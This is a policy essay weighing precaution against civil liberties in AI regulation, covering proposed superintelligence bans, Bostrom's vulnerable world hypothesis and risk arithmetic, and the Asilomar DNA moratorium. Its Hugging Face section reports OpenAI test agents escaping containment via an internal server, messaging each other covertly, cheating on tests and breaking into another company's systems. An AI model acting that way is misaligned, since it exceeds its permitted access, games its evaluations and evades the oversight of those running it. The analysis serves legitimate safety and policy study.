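# Precaution and civil liberties in the control of fast-moving technology

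## The dispute and the tests used to judge it

Precaution, in the control of technology, means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. Civil liberties are the individual's protections against the state, chiefly privacy, free speech, due process and free association. The two conflict when a technology develops faster than knowledge of its effects, because a government that wants to act in time has to restrict people based on a forecast. Scientists, philosophers and legislators have had this dispute over nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and in 2026 it is mainly about artificial intelligence (AI).

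Much of the current argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban it, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to support such a law and seek an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development as well as a ban, and says this cannot wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders. Opponents answer that a state able to enforce such a ban would itself be dangerous.

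### Two arguments

People who want binding rules usually reason along these lines:

1. The technology is on course for capabilities that could kill very many people or escape human control, and nobody could undo the harm afterwards.
2. Developers will not hold back for long of their own accord, since whoever stops alone loses ground to the rest.
3. A rule with the state's penalties behind it can restrain all of them at once.
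4. Governments should therefore impose binding rules before the harm arrives.

Their opponents start from the enforcement:

1. A rule against a dangerous technology works only if the state can find the people who break it. Where the technology spreads as easily as software, that takes surveillance of a great many people.
2. It also takes an authority strong enough to stop any offender, including offenders abroad.
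3. People who hold such powers abuse them and rarely give them back.
4. An effective rule therefore brings something close to authoritarian control: power over people that no general law, independent review or election restrains.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, holds a severe form of the first position. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he calls human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

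*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, takes the second position. It describes "glass cannons", technologies such as gene synthesis that are cheap and fragile but let one person do damage on a scale that once required a state. The essay warns that this threat makes a "Zero-Tolerance State" tempting, with predictive policing, algorithmic control of online speech and licences for dangerous knowledge. It recommends early warning systems and spare capacity in critical infrastructure instead. Its evidence that surveillance fails is thin, because it cites terrorist attacks, from Boston to Paris, that mass surveillance did not prevent, without showing how many others surveillance may have prevented.

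AEI's essay also accepts the other side's opening premise, calling the present age "extraordinarily dangerous". A reader could believe every premise in both lists, and would then think that humanity needs binding rules and that those rules will corrupt the governments that enforce them. So the two arguments don't contradict each other about the danger, although many people dispute it.

The two sides first disagree about how many people a rule must reach. Supporters assume that a rule can work without watching everyone, and their opponents deny it. Krueger thinks the most robust way to end the race is to stop making advanced AI chips. His suggestion is a good test because few factories can make these chips, so the rule would bind only a handful of companies and require no intrusion into anyone's home. If that is enough, the opponents are wrong that a rule requires watching everyone, but they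 are right if people can do the dangerous work on ordinary hardware.

The second disagreement is over whether measures short of compulsion, such as voluntary commitments, liability for damage or better defences, would be enough. The third is about the people who hold the power, and whether legal limits on them last. On this third point, either side could cite The Jakarta Post's observation that once politicians treat AI as a matter of national security, they become more willing to impose restrictions despite the economic cost, and companies that used to deal with technology ministries have to deal with defence establishments and security agencies.

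There is some evidence that disagreements about the danger itself are mainly about facts rather than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI, and 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers differed mainly over what causes what and what will happen. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast, and the comparison doesn't cover how to police the danger. But "surveillance powers spread" and "a rule on chips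 would be enough" are also claims about causes and forecasts, so evidence can change people's views on them.

### Where the arguments come from

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made the classic case for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued for giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes are enormous and prediction is poor. He worried most about slow ecological ruin. He also wrote about a possible need for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and scholars still argue over what he meant. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads the passage as a warning, meant to make people restrain themselves while they still had the choice. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) instead presents Jonas as wanting a government in control of all aspects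 of life, and his ethics as something liberal democracy cannot accommodate. Both readings are compatible with Jonas's own formula, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

In a 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the argument to self-replicating technology. He called for "relinquishment" of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics whose products might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He conceded that verifying that researchers had complied would strain privacy and commercial secrecy.

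The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that broad bans drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow relinquishment. For instance, nanotechnologists might agree never to build a device that can replicate in the natural environment, or might design replicators that have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He also accepted some limits on liberty, since his list of protections included regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance" by the police. At a 2009 conference in New York, The New Atlantis reported, he told the audience that only totalitarian governments could enforce relinquishment. This is consistent with his earlier position only if the objection applies to broad bans and not to narrow ones, which is roughly what he had told Joy.

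Other replies to Joy focused on enforcement. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, an essay of May 2000, described relinquishment as merely a utopian fantasy that became a "frightening dystopia" once someone added coercion. In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, the novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that forms of relinquishment are probably bad if they need "nonrelinquished enforcement". An enforcer who keeps the forbidden tools to police everyone else ends up with a monopoly on them.

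David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, had proposed a different solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He thought cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, so citizens should insist on watching the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier later objected that mutual exposure does little for the weaker party, since a citizen who learns a police officer's name still cannot arrest the officer.

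In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default. He put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop them, who must first make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Someone who finds the case against superintelligence compelling can accept this rule and still want a ban.

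Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, gave the liberty argument its most dramatic form in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes the recordings. Thiel claims that the Antichrist will come to power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising peace and safety, and that the result will be a one-world state. He named the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He has also made the argument without the theology, telling the *New York Times* that "one-world governance" is people's default answer to existential risks, a remark that Lonsdale repeats in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. His concrete examples are financial. He says that tax treaties, sanctions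 and the surveillance of payments have made it "quite difficult to hide one's money".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, raises two objections to Thiel's theory. The first is that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his investments. His financial interest is a reason for suspicion, but he could still be right. The second is more serious: if regulators are servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any particular regulation in good faith. Treating every alarm as a bid for power also leaves no way to recognise a justified one. The narrower claim that fear of catastrophe is a very good pretext for gaining power survives these objections, and it can be tested against history.

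### Acting before the proof

Jonas and Joy wanted society to act early, which is when people know least about a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can change a new technology cheaply but cannot yet tell which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later at low cost.

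The Collingridge dilemma also applies to government powers. A legislature can easily refuse a new surveillance power before any agency depends on it, but nobody knows then how officials will use it.

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to this uncertainty, and it has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Governments adopted this form in the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so the state forbids a risky activity until whoever wants to do it shows that it is safe.

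The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. Strict testing keeps harmful drugs off the market, but patients die waiting for good ones, so a regulator who must avoid every unproven risk may neither require the tests nor waive them. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this conflict because they look at one risk at a time.

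Sunstein's objection applies to both sides. Releasing a powerful AI system might lead to a catastrophe, but forbidding it might prevent the discovery of cures it would have helped to find, and enforcing the ban might help to build a tyranny. Thiel's warning is itself a strong precautionary argument, with the state as the hazard. Sunstein allowed special care against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the regulator also counts the dangers of the precaution. His objection does not apply to the weak form of the principle, which permits early action but does not help regulators choose which action to take.

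Past false alarms also do little to settle the dispute. Jonas pointed out that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so a successful prophecy looks mistaken afterwards. The same is true of warnings about tyranny that led a legislature to add safeguards.

### When compulsion becomes authoritarian

Compulsion means a rule backed by the state's penalties or force. Most of it is unremarkable, such as speed limits for drivers and hygiene laws for restaurants. Friedrich Hayek, the economist whose *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) warned that central planning leads to tyranny, accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. But he feared officials who decide case by case, without rules announced in advance.

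His distinction gives the first of five marks that separate an ordinary binding rule from authoritarian control. Two examples from opposite extremes show how the marks work. The first is aircraft certification, which is about as strict as peacetime regulation gets. A manufacturer may not put an airliner into service until a public authority has approved the design. Rao reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (2026) that one of the so-called godfathers of AI has argued that governments should approach AI like medicine or aviation. The second example is a system that watches everyone all the time for signs of forbidden work, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered as a last defence in his "vulnerable world hypothesis".

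| Mark | Aircraft certification | Universal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| General rule: the same published terms hold for everyone in the same position | Published safety standards hold for every manufacturer | Everyone comes under watch, but secret criteria decide whom officials pursue |
| Stated reasons: the authority explains its decision to the person it affects | The regulator tells the applicant which standard the design fails | An explanation would give away the method, so agencies withhold it |
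| Independent review: an outside body can overturn the decision | Courts can set aside the regulator's orders | People who do not know that anyone is watching them cannot appeal |
| Revocability: a later government can end the rule and its effects | The legislature can amend the statute, and little stays behind | Repeal leaves the records and sensors in place, and those in office can turn them on rivals who want repeal |
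| Few people bound | Manufacturers, airlines and their staff; passengers need no permit | The whole population |

Secrecy can make review unavailable in practice. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The programme was secret, so they had no way to show this.

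Most real proposals fall between the two columns, passing some tests and failing others. A law against one named company binds few people but is not general, so it would be better to cover any developer above a stated threshold. Definitions can also be a problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the senator's bill would ban. If so, a rule that seems to bind a few laboratories would reach many ordinary users and firms.

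The five marks also do not show whether a rule works. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX under a system that meets all five, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

### The order of the questions

Courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe use the proportionality test to judge measures that restrict people's rights. The judge asks in turn whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would serve it as well, and whether the benefit justifies the restriction. A measure that fails any step fails the test. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights.

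Leaving the weighing until last is useful when one side is talking about extinction. If it came first, a large enough catastrophe would outweigh any loss of liberty, however small its probability, and the fear of permanent tyranny could likewise outweigh any gain in safety. Under the test, a rule fails before any weighing if it does not reduce the danger or if it reaches further than an equally effective alternative. The requirement that the alternative be equally effective is a weak spot, because when nobody has tried the milder measure, a judge has to guess how well it would work, and judges tend to defer to governments that plead an emergency.

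Preventing mass death is plainly a legitimate aim for a rule on AI, so the first question to settle is whether the danger is serious and likely enough to justify compulsion. Most of the inquiry is a search for a less restrictive measure, starting with what voluntary restraint, liability and better defences can achieve. If they fall short, a judge considers whom a rule should bind and how inspectors can check compliance without watching the population. The judge then considers who may halt a model, a practical question since the shutdown of two AI models in June 2026, and whether the state may also restrict publication, code and private computing. This part of the inquiry also covers limits on the government's own use of AI, since the enforcer may be the greater threat. The harm to rights includes the chance that a power will outlive its purpose or spread to others, so the judge needs some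 way of predicting that. The last step is to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of lasting tyranny, meaning authoritarian rule so secure that people cannot remove it for a very long time, if ever.

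## Judging whether the danger calls for compulsion

Governments already use compulsion against dangers far smaller than extinction. They certify aircraft because a crash can kill a few hundred people. A rule that intrudes on everybody's life needs more argument. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the most detailed attempt to say when a danger would justify such a rule.

### The urn of inventions

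Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as his example of this luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way to make a bomb from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep it secret, but he would have had to tell his colleagues why to persuade them not to publish. If the government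 closed the physics departments, the students shut out of them would try to guess the reason, and some would get it right. After the first few cities were destroyed, the state might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

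The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives that condition three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every crime that almost everyone condemns.
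- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent regional destruction.

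He then sorts the possible black balls by how the disaster would come about.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so or to risk it | A nuclear power that can safely wipe out its rival by striking first |
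| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of three |
| Type-0 | The technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning people go ahead because they have misjudged it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, although he favours avoiding particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Changing motives does little against a Type-1 technology, because one remaining person who wants to cause mass destruction may be enough to do it. So he turns to policing, which could stop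 individuals, and to global governance, which could stop states. A Type-1 danger may need both, since somebody could release a pathogen in a country that refuses to police its citizens.

Bostrom imagines the policing as a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer through the device or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The US$140 is hypothetical, and he does not work out what the tags and monitoring stations would cost.

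Bostrom isn't proposing the tag, and he deliberately gave it an Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government could use it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether more surveillance and stronger global governance would be good on balance. He claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason in their favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He suggests starting with modest measures: background checks in some biological laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and a few closely monitored companies that synthesise DNA for everybody else.

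Bostrom goes further than those measures when he argues that states might have to build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, because a reliable one would take years to build and the warning before a Type-1 disaster might last only days. He himself calls the risk this creates "turnkey totalitarianism". This is precaution at its most demanding, because states could not justify waiting on the grounds that no danger is visible. Collingridge's dilemma applies to such a system as well.

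### How many people could do it, and how many would try

Suppose that in a Type-1 danger, *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has probability *p* of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance that a given person does not cause a catastrophe that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The yearly risk is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a million people are able to act, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year, the risk that at least one of them will is about 9.5 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years. If only 10,000 people are able to act, the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent a year.

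| Yearly chance that one able person does it | 10,000 people able | 1 million able | 100 million able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

While the risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*, so cutting either number a hundredfold has the same effect. A government reduces *n* by controlling a scarce material, machine or service. It needs to know where the enrichment plants or DNA synthesisers are, but can leave everyone else alone. To reduce *p* a hundredfold among a million people, it has to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. In the 9.5 per cent example, somebody makes an attempt about once in ten years, so officials would have to watch a million people for a decade to catch one of them, and would get many false alarms. Someone who cares about civil liberties should therefore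 want the government to limit access wherever it can.

Limiting access has two weaknesses. It does nothing if the ingredients are already everywhere, as with the battery and the glass, in which case the right-hand column of the table applies. It also leaves the risk from insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any test of legitimate access. But a government can vet and supervise 10,000 specialists, which is far less intrusive than a tag for everybody.

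The calculation can't establish how large the risk is, because *p* is hardly known and there is no record of such attempts from which to estimate it. Suppose that 10,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe for fifty years and that none had done so. A statistician could then say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that *p* was below about 6 in a million. Those fifty years would be consistent with a *p* just under that limit or one a thousand times smaller. If a million people later gained the same ability, the higher value would make a catastrophe almost certain within a year, while the lower would put the risk at about 0.6 per cent.

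Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. That is a share of the population, so it has to be converted to a yearly rate. If each such person made one successful attempt in fifty years of adult life, *p* would be 1 in 50 million, and a million able people would produce a risk of about 2 per cent a year. Anyone who thinks most attempts would fail, as terrorists' attempts at mass killing often have, would put the risk lower still.

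The formula also wrongly treats people as independent. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give others the idea, which would raise *p* for everyone at once. But the years of training that a difficult technology requires may deter the people most inclined to misuse it.

Because the uncertainty is so wide, Bostrom expects little from small improvements in human nature. He thinks halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the table, halving *p* lowers a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent to about 5 per cent, but where 100 million people are able to act, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, it lowers the risk only from over 99.9 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Nobody knows which of these cases a new technology would resemble. The same reasoning counts against any rule that reduces access only slightly.

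### Objections to the hypothesis

Few people want mass destruction, and those who do often lack the skill to cause it. Most terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so a government can deter them or bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake have trouble finding competent help. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained chemists, but the attack killed about a dozen people. Bostrom replies that both Aum and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, so people were protected more by the difficulty of getting such weapons than by a lack of motive. That seems right about the past, but it doesn't show that some future technology will remove the difficulty, as the hypothesis requires.

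Critics also point out that defence improves along with attack. Bostrom partly agrees, and wants societies to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. But he doubts that this is enough, because some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may never have an adequate defence. Software is a more hopeful case, since defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find security flaws. But defenders then have to repair every affected machine, because attackers need only one unrepaired machine. A column in Mint describes this race over one of many bugs that AI had exposed, a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. How far societies can rely on defence before resorting to compulsion depends a good deal on how fast such repairs reach the affected machines.

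A third reply to Bostrom is that his hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, and people could decide to stop funding it and carrying it out. Bostrom rejects a general halt but accepts narrow ones, which puts him close to Kurzweil's position on nanotechnology. The difficulty is getting rivals to stop together. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that their arsenals might destroy them, yet at the peak they together had 70,000 warheads. Such agreements aren't hopeless, though, since governments did agree in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

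The strongest objection to the panopticon, though not to the hypothesis, is that the monitoring system would itself be a vulnerability. Someone who wanted to do enormous harm would have a strong reason to seek a job in it. If the system seemed to work, governments would let other defences lapse and be badly prepared when it failed. Once people were wearing the tags, it would take almost no extra effort to use them against ordinary crime or political opponents.

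Bostrom's answer is a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only what the task requires. He admits that this may not be achievable in practice. In a note he also describes a regime that kills much of its own population because an AI police force can suppress any revolt and robots can do the work. He classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability, so his classification allows that the means of enforcement could themselves be the black ball. A lasting tyranny would also count against compulsion.

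### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task with many steps on a computer without waiting for a person to approve each step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and used the same server to leave one another messages. Some then looked for solutions to the test on other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face's servers using exposed credentials and previously unknown security flaws, and obtained a limited amount of private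 data.

An independent investigation by METR, a research institute that tests AI agents, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Much of this effort was pointless even as cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, and the grading program checked only the answer, so the break-in gained them no marks. In their reasoning, the agents had assumed that the program would also check how they found it.

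People have drawn different lessons from this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and, as CyberScoop (2026) reported, concluded that alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline supports Axios. One of its teams saw agents using the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not understand what the board was. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had another one.

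Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, took a milder view. According to Fortune (2026), he said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

The most detailed sceptical interpretation is in a Breakthrough Journal essay by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, who do not claim expertise in AI. They see no sign that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, with the standard safeguards off. They add that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings meant to test their limits, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

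Most of this fits OpenAI's account, which also traces the behaviour to rewarded cheating, but the behaviour is still a problem even if it came from training. The claim about test settings is weaker, because the first message on the board dates from a training run in May. The behaviour was also not limited to one company. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers. But the essay is right that these events happened inside laboratories. This matters for lawmakers, because a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have prevented the break-in.

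In Bostrom's scheme the incident looks most like a small accident of Type-0 or Type-2a, depending on why OpenAI restarted the tests. It doesn't support a Type-1 danger, because no malicious person was involved. If OpenAI would have restarted the tests even without competitors, because it had misjudged the risk, the case is a hidden flaw of Type-0, and the remedy is better testing and more caution. The case is Type-2a if OpenAI restarted them because it would have fallen behind its rivals by waiting. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in that class, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. The published record isn't enough to determine OpenAI's reasons.

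In a Type-2a danger, the risk comes from a handful of powerful actors, so a rule has to bind them but does not require watching the population. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even worsen conflict between states. The opponents' claim that an effective rule needs mass surveillance is therefore weak here. Their objection about power over foreign countries is stronger, because somebody has to restrain developers that another state protects.

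OpenAI also predicts that many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. If they do, and if those abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe, *n* could rise very quickly and the danger would begin to look like Type-1.

### Attacks on networks and work with pathogens

Evidence for a Type-1 danger would have to show that AI lets many more people do something terrible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for this in computer security. It has AI agents attack simulated company networks, which takes a long series of linked steps. Newer models have got much further than older ones. The tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack that would otherwise take a skilled person many hours. They are weaker evidence about attacks on real organisations, whose security staff may notice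 an intruder and respond.

Even a very capable hacking tool probably falls short of being a black ball. Bostrom allows that moderate harm can add up to a Type-1 vulnerability if it becomes extremely easy to cause. But victims can usually restore a network from backups, so to do that, the attacks would have to hit many essential services faster than people could repair them. The tests support the claim that *n* is rising for serious cybercrime, but they don't show that it is rising for the devastation of civilisation.

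A pathogen could come much closer to that. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people working for a year would kill billions. Researchers tested one part of this worry in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. They gave some of the novices help from mid-2025 AI models and found no significant difference in performance between the two groups. This is better evidence than a written quiz, because laboratory work depends on manual skills that a chatbot may not be able to teach.

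The result is evidence against the idea that those models had already turned beginners into capable virologists, but it can't exclude a smaller effect. If four people had succeeded in one group of about 75 and eight in the other, the success rate would have doubled, yet the difference would not be statistically significant by a standard test. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial did not include people with laboratory training, whom advice might help more. A Type-1 danger would be gravest in biology, but the best direct evidence does not yet show one there.

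### The case that these are familiar risks

The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than the alarm suggests. Criminals already attack networks, and governments already worry about germ weapons. On this view, AI is a powerful tool used by people whom the law already covers, and talk of machines with their own purposes distracts from those people. Despite its scepticism, the essay takes the danger seriously and calls an AI-enabled nuclear war unthinkable whether or not anyone survives it.

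The Mint column reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Its author thinks fears of a sudden leap to superintelligence are giving way to concerns about ordinary cybersecurity problems, partly because such a leap would soon run out of chips and power. He notes that the share prospectus of the AI company Anthropic mentions existential risks to humanity three times and national security 22 times, and that investors have bought cybersecurity shares without obviously betting on the end of the world. The market evidence is very weak because, as the column itself jokes, avoiding the shares won't save anyone from extinction, and nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end.

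*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a more careful reason for doubt. It separates the steps between an AI failure and a permanent disaster: the failure has to have serious effects in the world, those effects have to spread, people have to fail to stop them, and humanity has to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face incident is evidence for the early steps, because the agents escaped and damaged somebody else's security. It is evidence against the later ones, because OpenAI did stop the agents, though not until about two months after the first message.

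Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't establish one. A government doesn't need one to justify every rule. If a company's agents can break into another firm while its managers misread the warnings, that is enough to consider a legal duty to contain the agents and report such incidents, just as a government regulates a factory that might poison a river. A general ban on superintelligence needs a further argument about where the technology is heading. Justifying Bostrom's freedom tag would require evidence that ordinary people can, or very soon will be able to, cause mass death with things the state can't keep from them.

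Treating the danger as familiar doesn't guarantee a mild response either. The Mint columnist makes light of extinction, yet he expects Washington to strictly control who may use the most powerful models. He also expects the American and Chinese bureaucracies to manage AI's arrival in the world economy. He thinks ordinary fears about national security will be enough to bring this about.

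## Trying restraint, liability and defence before compulsion

Under the proportionality test, a binding rule on AI fails if a milder measure would reduce the danger as much. Developers might restrain themselves voluntarily, liability for damages might make them more careful, or better defences might make society less vulnerable. People have tried all three on earlier technologies and some on AI, so a judge can examine the results.

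### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another's and copying it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces the alarm about this method to an experiment that copied an animal gene. That gene was harmless, but the method would presumably work just as well for genes that make toxins or cause cancer.

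In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one kind put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into self-copying DNA, and the other added DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

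The following February about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict guidelines. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two principles were that researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

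The moratorium relied only on persuasion and lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, adopted guidelines shortly after the meeting, as the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation notes. It made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost some of his grants. The guidelines didn't bind privately funded companies, which mostly followed them voluntarily. These arrangements didn't satisfy everyone, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for some months.

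A funding condition is milder than a law, because a researcher can avoid the rule by refusing the money. But it works only where the state funds the research, and private investors pay for most frontier AI. The biologists also gave up little by holding back. The letter covered a small part of their field, and there was little money yet in being first. Genentech, which commercialised the technique, opened only in 1976.

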